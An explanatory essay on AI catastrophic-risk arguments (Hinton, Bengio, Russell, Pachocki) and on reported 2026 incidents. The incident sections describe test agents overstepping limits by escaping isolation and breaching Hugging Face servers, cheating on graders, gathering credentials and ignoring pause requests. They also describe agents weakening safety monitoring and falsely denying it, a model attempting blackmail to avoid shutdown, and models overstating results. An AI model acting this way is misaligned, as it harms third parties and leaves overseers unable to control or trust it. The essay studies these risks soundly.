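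A minority of prominent researchers did take the risk seriously. In its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, listed ten of them, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Hinton.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton had doubts about control long before he left Google. At a 2015 Royal Society conference in London, a reporter from The New Yorker asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he replied, "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the time, though, he expected AI to arrive "no sooner than 2070".

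Two observations changed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when AI would surpass human intelligence. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that Hinton realised neural networks are much better than people at sharing what they learn. (A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights.) He had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, but Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would become more intelligent than people.

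Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He also left so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. He thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made it inevitable that somebody would develop the technology. He had no solution to offer, and told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

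### Hinton's argument, step by step

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, compares digital computers with brains and with brain-like analog hardware. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained digital network is a list of numbers, its weights. Any suitable computer that loads the same list will behave the same way, so the network can outlive the machine it runs on.
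2. Thousands of copies can study different data at the same time. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and all of them then apply the average change.
3. Brains cannot do this. What a person has learned depends on the peculiarities of one brain and dies with it. People can pass on knowledge only by teaching, which is slow.
4. Digital networks can also learn by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analog hardware.
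5. Digital systems are therefore probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent.
6. If such a system ever wanted to take control, people would probably be unable to stop it.

Suppose one weight stands at 0.500 in three copies of a network. The copy processing French text calculates that the weight should rise by 0.004, the copy processing chemistry that it should fall by 0.001, and the copy processing computer code that it should rise by 0.003. The average change is a rise of 0.002, so the weight becomes 0.502 in all three copies. Each copy has now learned a little from all three texts, though it processed only one. Repeating this for every weight over many batches of data lets one network learn from far more text than a person could read.

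Computers can share what they have learned much faster than people can. Bengio, who adopted this part of the argument, puts the capacity of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, transmitting a network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 trillion bits in total, would take about 13,000 years. A data link carrying 400 billion bits per second would need 40 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the computers' advantage, because a good teacher does not have to transmit a whole brain. A sentence such as "wash your hands before surgery" passes on the result of decades of medical experience in a few seconds.

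The first four steps mostly describe how the technology works. The fifth is less secure, because knowing more is not the same as being more intelligent. Ng's example of the translation programs counts against it, since a learner that needs thousands of times as much text may know more but be worse at learning. In Brown's account, Hinton answered that models like GPT-4 know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. The mathematical results of 2026 give the fifth step much better support than it had in 2023, because finding new proofs takes more than stored knowledge.

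The sixth step begins with "if", and sharing weights does not make a system more likely to seek control. Hinton gives other arguments for why a system might. He told the audience at Brown that a system that can set its own subgoals will soon find that more control helps with almost any task. Bostrom had made the same point about winning a game. Hinton also expects competing superintelligences to undergo a kind of natural selection that favours those best at grabbing resources, according to a summary published by Claremont McKenna College. That is in tension with his remark that digital minds should be less prone to war because they did not evolve. Both can be true only if the selection starts after people have built them.

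On whether people could stop a superintelligent AI, Hinton likes to ask listeners for a case in which something less smart controlled something smarter. In 2015 he gave one himself, a baby controlling its mother, which he attributed to biological hardwiring. Governments of ordinary ability also control brilliant scientists through laws, money and police. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also looks for gaps in the argument that far greater intelligence would bring AI systems power and resources. But a superintelligence might be much further ahead of a government than any scientist is, and the baby's control depends entirely on its mother caring about it. Hinton draws a similar lesson, saying that the most urgent question in AI research is how to ensure that these systems never want to take control.

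Copying makes a badly aligned system more dangerous, because every copy would have the same harmful goal and destroying one computer would leave the other copies intact. Copying also helps developers, who can test one copy thousands of times and then correct all of them at once, which nobody can do with people. Hinton's comparison with the brain is therefore a good argument that AI could soon overtake people, but the conclusion that it would turn against them needs separate support.

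### How ChatGPT shortened Bengio's forecast

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, describes his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When he read an early version of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he understood its warning about losing control of superhuman AI but still felt good about his work. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also expected future AI to work quite differently, which would make it hard to design safeguards in advance.

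When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had considered the main missing piece. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and more or better data, without any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap, and if scaling had already achieved so much, one more good idea might be enough.

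In 2023, Bengio cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, he gave the same range for *superhuman* AI, with 95% confidence, and said his earlier range had been 20 to 100 years. The two versions differ slightly, so the percentages are best read as rough impressions. Either way, his range ran from about 2028 to 2043, within the lifetimes of his children and young grandson. He signed that spring's open letter on systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

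### His answers to the sceptics

Bengio wrote that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry, and he went through the objections one by one. He partly accepted some of them, agreeing that AI still lacked fundamental pieces and that researchers who solve one problem often find another behind it. But he argued that billions of dollars were now going into the search for those pieces, and that nobody could rule out success within a few years. Others told him that designing safeguards for superhuman AI was like writing airline safety rules before the Wright brothers had flown. He replied that the field was well past that stage because over 100 million people were using ChatGPT.

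Bengio also disputes the common objection that a superhuman AI would need no special work to align because it would understand what people want. He answers that understanding a wish is different from acting on it, just as companies find loopholes in laws whose purpose they understand.

To help people find where they disagree, he split the risk into four probabilities. *A* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford. *B* is the chance that someone then deliberately orders such a system to do something catastrophic, and *C* the chance that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defences hold anyway. The risk is then roughly:

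A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. With 50% for each of *A*, *B* and *C* and 80% for *D* (illustrative figures, not Bengio's), the risk is 7.5%. Increasing *B* to 95% raises the risk only to about 10%, whereas increasing *D* to 95% cuts it to about 2%. On these figures, whether society could withstand the attack is therefore a greater concern than whether a malicious person exists. Bengio doubts that society could withstand it, because people developed their defences against other people.

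Bengio's case rests more on caution than on any particular number. He cites a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to take every precaution. Bengio writes that scientists should not claim more than the evidence supports, but that decision-makers cannot always wait for the evidence. This is a good reason to fund safety research, which costs little compared with what is at stake. It is a weaker reason for measures such as halting development, which could also delay new medicines and other benefits.

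By 2024 Bengio had debated the subject many times, often with his friend Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton and does not think that today's systems pose catastrophic risks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio rejected a list of objections. One was that worrying about extinction is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. That objection would be fair if the probability were one in a billion, but it has much less force at 5%, the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey.

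### Doubting one's life's work

Bengio told the BBC that the situation was emotionally hard for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity. The BBC's May 2023 headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, a word he says he never used. Accepting the risk meant asking whether that work had been good at all, and he thinks most people will look for a reassuring argument before they face that question, as he did. Thinking about his grandson, then 20 months old, made the question harder to avoid, and some days he wished he could go back to not having these thoughts.

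Bengio sees the same pressure in the AI companies. In January 2026 he said that people there come to see their own organisations as inherently good, and that the mind suppresses thoughts that threaten this self-image (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). This may well explain some researchers' calm, but it does not show that they are wrong. Fear can also distort judgement, and Bengio warns that both sides, himself included, can be biased.

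### LawZero and "Scientist AI"

Bengio responded by launching LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $30 million from donors, citing evidence that frontier models were becoming capable of deception, cheating and self-preservation (Fortune, 2025). LawZero's main project is an alternative design called Scientist AI.

Bengio thinks both stages of ordinary training give models goals that nobody intended. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people and may pick up something like their drive to survive. In reinforcement learning, it learns to win approval, which is not always the same as being honest. His proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview recorded that April, explains the method. Developers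 would separate the things people have said in the training material from facts that can be checked, such as mathematical proofs and measurements. If thousands of web pages claimed that the Earth was flat, the model would have to explain why people wrote them, and the best explanation would be that the writers were mistaken. When asked about the Earth's shape, it would give a probability and a measure of its confidence.

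Such a system would be non-agentic, meaning it would make predictions without acting on the world or preferring one outcome to another. It would first be used as a guardrail around ordinary agents. Suppose an agent at a hospital is about to delete some files that look unused. If the predictor estimates a 4% chance that they include patient records, and the hospital's limit is 0.1%, the software blocks the deletion. Bengio wants to turn the predictor into an agent later by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. He says mathematical guarantees would carry over, so the system would be extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord.

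He had not yet published the mathematics at the time of the interview. Any guarantee would hold only if the training met certain conditions, and it does not apply to LawZero's quicker experiments, which adapt existing models. Somebody would still have to define "harm", which again raises Wiener's problem of putting the right purpose into the machine. And no such guarantee protects against people who use the system for harmful ends.

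In October 2025, Bengio was still warning that the race between companies could bring extinction closer by producing machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Three months later he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. The two statements are compatible because he had become confident that researchers *could* build AI without hidden goals, not that companies would. He admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risks shared his confidence. By April he thought that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control.

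Scientist AI may come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026, and a version as large as the leading models would cost billions. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised this problem, Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him and that he saw no better path. That justifies trying, but it doesn't show that the work is likely to succeed in time. The guardrail is a better answer, because companies could add it to the agents they already have. But a predictor much weaker than the agent it monitors might not recognise a harmful plan, so LawZero cannot fall too far behind the companies.

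### Russell's route: the wrong objective

Russell was worried well before ChatGPT, and his argument does not depend on a timeline. In *Human Compatible* he argues that the field has been trying to build the wrong kind of machine. Its standard aim is a system that achieves whatever objective people give it, but people cannot write down everything they care about. The better the machine is at its task, the more damage it can do to whatever they left out. This argument generalizes Wiener's bottle factory example. Bengio's FAQ uses the book's example of fossil-fuel companies, which have harmed the climate in pursuit of profit.

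Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. Suppose a household robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot lets the owner decide first, she will approve the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). A robot that serves her interests would therefore leave the off switch alone. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best, and it weakens if the owner often makes bad choices.

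Russell and Bengio propose opposite solutions to the same problem. Russell would give a machine the purpose of serving people but make it unsure what that involves, while Bengio would start with a machine that has no purpose. Russell's account of the problem fits some failures of today's models very well, such as a coding model tampering with its tests. It fits others less well, because nobody writes a complete objective into a language model, and a model could learn the wrong goal even from perfectly chosen training scores.

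### What was new, and how much eminence should count

The new evidence Hinton and Bengio had in the spring of 2023 was about capability. PaLM explained jokes, ChatGPT wrote fluently, and GPT-4 reasoned better than its predecessor. Both men had assumed that human-level AI was decades away, so they were right to shorten their forecasts. But none of this showed that a capable system would resist control. For that claim, they relied on earlier arguments by Good, Bostrom and Russell. Turing had also anticipated Hinton's point about immortal machines that share knowledge, remarking in 1951 that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

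Evidence from models' behaviour came later. In early 2026 Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Artificial tests are weak evidence of what models will do in ordinary use, but they count in favour of the older arguments because proponents of those arguments predicted such behaviour long before any system was capable of it.

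Nobody can say that Hinton and Bengio do not understand how AI works. In 2015 it was easy to make that objection to people who worried about AI, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Hinton and Bengio also deserve credit for reaching a conclusion that cast doubt on their own achievements, although Bengio now leads an organisation that exists because of the risk. Their forecasting record is weaker, since by their own accounts both misjudged the pace of AI until late 2022. Their expertise is in training neural networks, not in how societies respond to dangerous technology. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees with both men.

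Their views are therefore a good reason to examine the argument for loss of control carefully, but they give little support to any particular probability of catastrophe. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general believe, because they do not select for people whose change of mind made the news. MIRI, which had been warning about AI for years and would have benefited from famous allies, wrote in 2017 that appearances of respectability are useful "but only to a point".

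## What has alarmed researchers inside the AI companies?

Since 2023, researchers at the AI companies have watched far more capable models misbehave, which gives them evidence that Hinton and Bengio did not have then. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist set out his reasons for alarm in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Based on internal results, he now expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences.

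Outsiders cannot check those internal results, and a company benefits when its chief scientist calls its products astonishingly powerful. But much of the essay consists of admissions that don't help OpenAI commercially, including that its main way of checking on its models is becoming less reliable.

### Training runs as experiments

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple step an enormous number of times, slightly adjusting the model's weights each time. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the model, but not the mechanisms that form inside it. Like neuroscientists studying a brain, they can identify some of these mechanisms afterwards but can't describe how the whole works. OpenAI makes testable predictions about its large training runs, but the results still sometimes surprise the company. Pachocki says results also become harder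 to interpret as models become more capable.

Current methods also improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how good a model is at mathematics but have only a vague idea of how good its judgement is. That matters because a model can become dangerous without matching people at everything. One that is superb at finding security flaws but poor at recognising when to stop is more worrying than one that is mediocre at both.

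### Why good behaviour in training may not last

Pachocki divides alignment into two kinds. *Goal alignment* means that a model tries to do the task it is given. *Value alignment* means that it acts on sound principles even when its instructions are unclear, its objectives conflict or somebody is trying to mislead it. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its data-storage bill. A goal-aligned agent would cut the bill, and a value-aligned agent would do so without touching the only backup of the payroll records, even though nobody mentioned the backup.

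No developer can train a model on every case it might face, so the model has to generalise, or apply what it learned to new situations. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models do this and probably won't have one soon without the help of more powerful AI. He wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, but good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that they would behave well without it.

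Developers rely on two main methods of alignment training. One is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning. A second AI usually compares the model's actions with a written set of principles and scores them. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Pachocki gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people into helping them, but they broke into computer systems, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

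The other method draws on pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the decent characters among the many it has learned to imitate. This can fail when the model then trains on very hard objectives, because it can learn to rationalise, bending its respectable-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this.

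Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and is the first model to benefit from some advances that OpenAI had worked on for a long time. OpenAI is judging its own product here, and Sol is a weak standard of comparison because some of its agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. Still, the improvement is evidence against the idea that alignment is hopeless. Comparing two models cannot settle Pachocki's concern that alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than general intelligence.

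### What the agents did in 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the breach of Hugging Face began with a test of how well models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online, then searched other organisations' computers for the test's answers. By OpenAI's timeline, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Over the following days they reached dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

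OpenAI found four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Earlier training had probably made the behaviour worse. During one run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating became more common and earned rewards.

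Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the days that agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The incident is weaker evidence of intent than the word "attack" suggests. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which would explain the incident without any wish to escape or hurt anyone. The test had also asked the models to break into software, so it cannot show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

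Innocent confusion does not explain everything the agents did either. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then went back to looking for a solution. A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". This is a small, real example of an AI system gathering resources, which is one step in the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Support for that step had been mostly theoretical. The goal here was a test score, and the agents' plans were often clumsy. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

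OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It tightened its test environments and delayed some training. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused another unreleased model that summer after it escaped its isolated test computer and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had described that case a day before admitting responsibility for the breach.

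By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many cases OpenAI missed. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A false denial looks like deliberate deception, but language models also misreport their own actions by mistake.

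Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in the four cases.

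### Checks that are getting weaker

Because no theory predicts how a model will generalise, developers have to observe what it does. Pachocki says that being able to check alignment methods is now arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Whether monitoring a model's reasoning works depends on what training rewards. A coding agent might write, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll delete the test that detects it," and a monitor could flag the sentence. If developers penalised that sentence in training, the agent could avoid the penalty by fixing the bug, or by deleting the test without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore tries to score only the results, not the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. The company hid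 the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users largely to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look respectable.

Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this check less and less, and he gives three reasons. Agents now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary OpenAI wants to keep. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down, so more of their thinking is hidden from readers.

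The Hugging Face breach shows that the method is useful, but only if someone reads the agents' reasoning in time and understands what it means. The agents wrote down their doubts and plans in plain words, which helped investigators reconstruct events. They left their first improvised message on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI did not uncover the campaign until July 19, when its ordinary cybersecurity monitoring raised an alert.

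Pre-release tests have a related weakness. METR's *Notes* summarise an experiment from November 2026 in which AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The experiment does not show that this makes the models behave better in alignment tests.

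Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, offers a way to check models without relying on what they write. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with signals from inside the network, and does not call any of the problems with monitoring insurmountable.

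### How quickly is AI improving?

These weaknesses would be less alarming if developers had decades to fix them. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that progress is speeding up, though each has problems.

The most striking change is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has fallen much faster since February 2026. gw thinks OpenAI was catching up on neglected work, and two details support this. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a fairer guide than the recent rate. Based on the two rates Cotra and Denain calculated, the average fall from late 2022 to November 2026 is roughly 0.05 a year, about double the slow rate and a third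 of the fast one.

The loss may also be a poor guide to ability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that two broad capability indices showed no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. The speed-up that came with reasoning models is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four capability measures.

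METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic to learn whether AI was causing the acceleration. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Readers have little means of checking these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

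The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offers a sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents for OpenAI's jump, because agents were too weak then, so Anthropic's jump may just be the result of the same change in training, made later. This is a serious alternative to METR's 80%, although METR's researchers saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

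METR's estimate immediately affected the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. (This is consistent with speed doubling and AI accounting for 80% of the increase on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will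 surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
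| Anthropic's data on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the methods draw on METR's estimate and others on information from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors and said that self-reports may be too optimistic. Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. The forecasts have since moved a long way because of one heavily redacted report, and the next report could move them back.

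AI models have been less impressive when tested directly as researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

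Reports from inside OpenAI suggest how AI can speed up research without being very inventive. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding help sessions because agents now solved most of the problems. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of around two and four times but urged caution about both, because accurate experiments on productivity are very hard to run.

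The work still left to humans limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose coding and experiments take up 80 of every 100 hours of research, and AI does that part four times as fast. The same research then takes 40 hours, 20 for the automated part and 20 for everything else, so it goes 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would limit the speedup to five times. That limit disappears once AI can also choose the questions and invent the methods, which Epoch AI's two models mostly failed to do.

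### Why automated research worries staff most

Developers can guard against a particular dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, by restricting who uses the model, blocking certain requests and giving defenders time to repair their systems. Automated research has no comparable safeguard, because it produces another model whose abilities and values nobody has yet tested. Automated research could improve every dangerous skill at once, and it would also change the systems that developers are trying to learn to monitor.

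Faster research also leaves less time for testing. If a developer produces a new model every year and proper testing takes three months, testing fills 25% of the interval between models. A 1.7-fold acceleration would shorten that interval to about seven months, and testing would fill over 40% of it. With a sixfold acceleration, the next model would be ready in two months, before testers had finished with the last one. Developers could wait for the tests, but then people would be the slowest part of the process, and every company would be under pressure to remove them from it. Pachocki sees the core challenge as automating research while keeping people involved in each improvement.

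Automation could also help with safety. Pachocki notes that advances in alignment and monitoring have often come from general AI progress, and he wants automated researchers to work on both. A thousand AI researchers looking for flaws in a model might find more than a small human team. But training favours skills that are easy to measure. For an automated researcher working on capabilities, a lower loss is a clear sign of success, but a claim that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations may look right for years before it fails. Epoch AI could catch its models overstating their results because it had a human method to compare them with. There may be nothing similar to compare a new alignment method with, and the researcher making claims about it could itself be a system whose honesty is in doubt.

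Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also directs OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes it is the only way to remain at the frontier.

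## Why do companies keep building systems that their own researchers fear?

Pachocki does not recommend that the whole field do what he is doing at OpenAI. He stresses that he is not calling a great acceleration of AI research "the right collective action", especially in the short term. The usual explanation for why his work differs from his advice is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or country to move faster, or accept more risk, because rivals might. That pressure can affect people who are sincere about the danger.

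### Why each developer speeds up

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a slow pace, which leaves time for testing, and a fast one. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one developer, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 5 |
| A goes fast | A 5, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by going slowly too and 5 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 4 each by going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI companies' situation this way. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer certain that its rival would go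 slowly would still gain by going fast. A penalty of more than 1 point for going fast would solve it, but somebody else has to impose it.

If the payoff of going fast alone falls from 5 to 3, because a disaster would strike the winner too, going fast alone becomes worse than slowing down together (3 against 4). Neither developer then has a reason to break away, as long as each can verify what the other is doing. But going fast is still the better reply to a fast rival (2 against 1), so a race is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. With these payoffs, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. At 40%, slowing down is worth 2.2 on average and going fast is worth 2.4.

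Which of the two games describes AI depends on how bad and how likely disaster is. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates the point at which one turns into the other. Count a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as 0, and suppose that a developer building it alone gains *W* if the system is safe and loses *D* if it is not. Building alone is a bad bet once the chance of disaster exceeds

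W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer building alone should go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Someone who accepts the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys would have to think disaster at least 19 times as bad to decide against building. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because this developer has no rivals.

At least two heads of frontier developers have described preferences that fit a stag hunt, in which each player would cooperate if sure that the others would. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.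 An executive risks nothing by favouring a pause that he expects never to happen, so these answers are only modest evidence of what either company would do.

A company may even join a race it expects to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market has enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose a company gains 10 if it wins and there is no disaster, loses 40 if there is a disaster, and has a rival that will build AGI anyway with a 30% chance of disaster. If the company stays out, it loses 12 on average. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it loses 8.5, because it faces the same disaster but might get the prize. Joining would still be better if the extra competition raised the chance of disaster to 37%. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says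 such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

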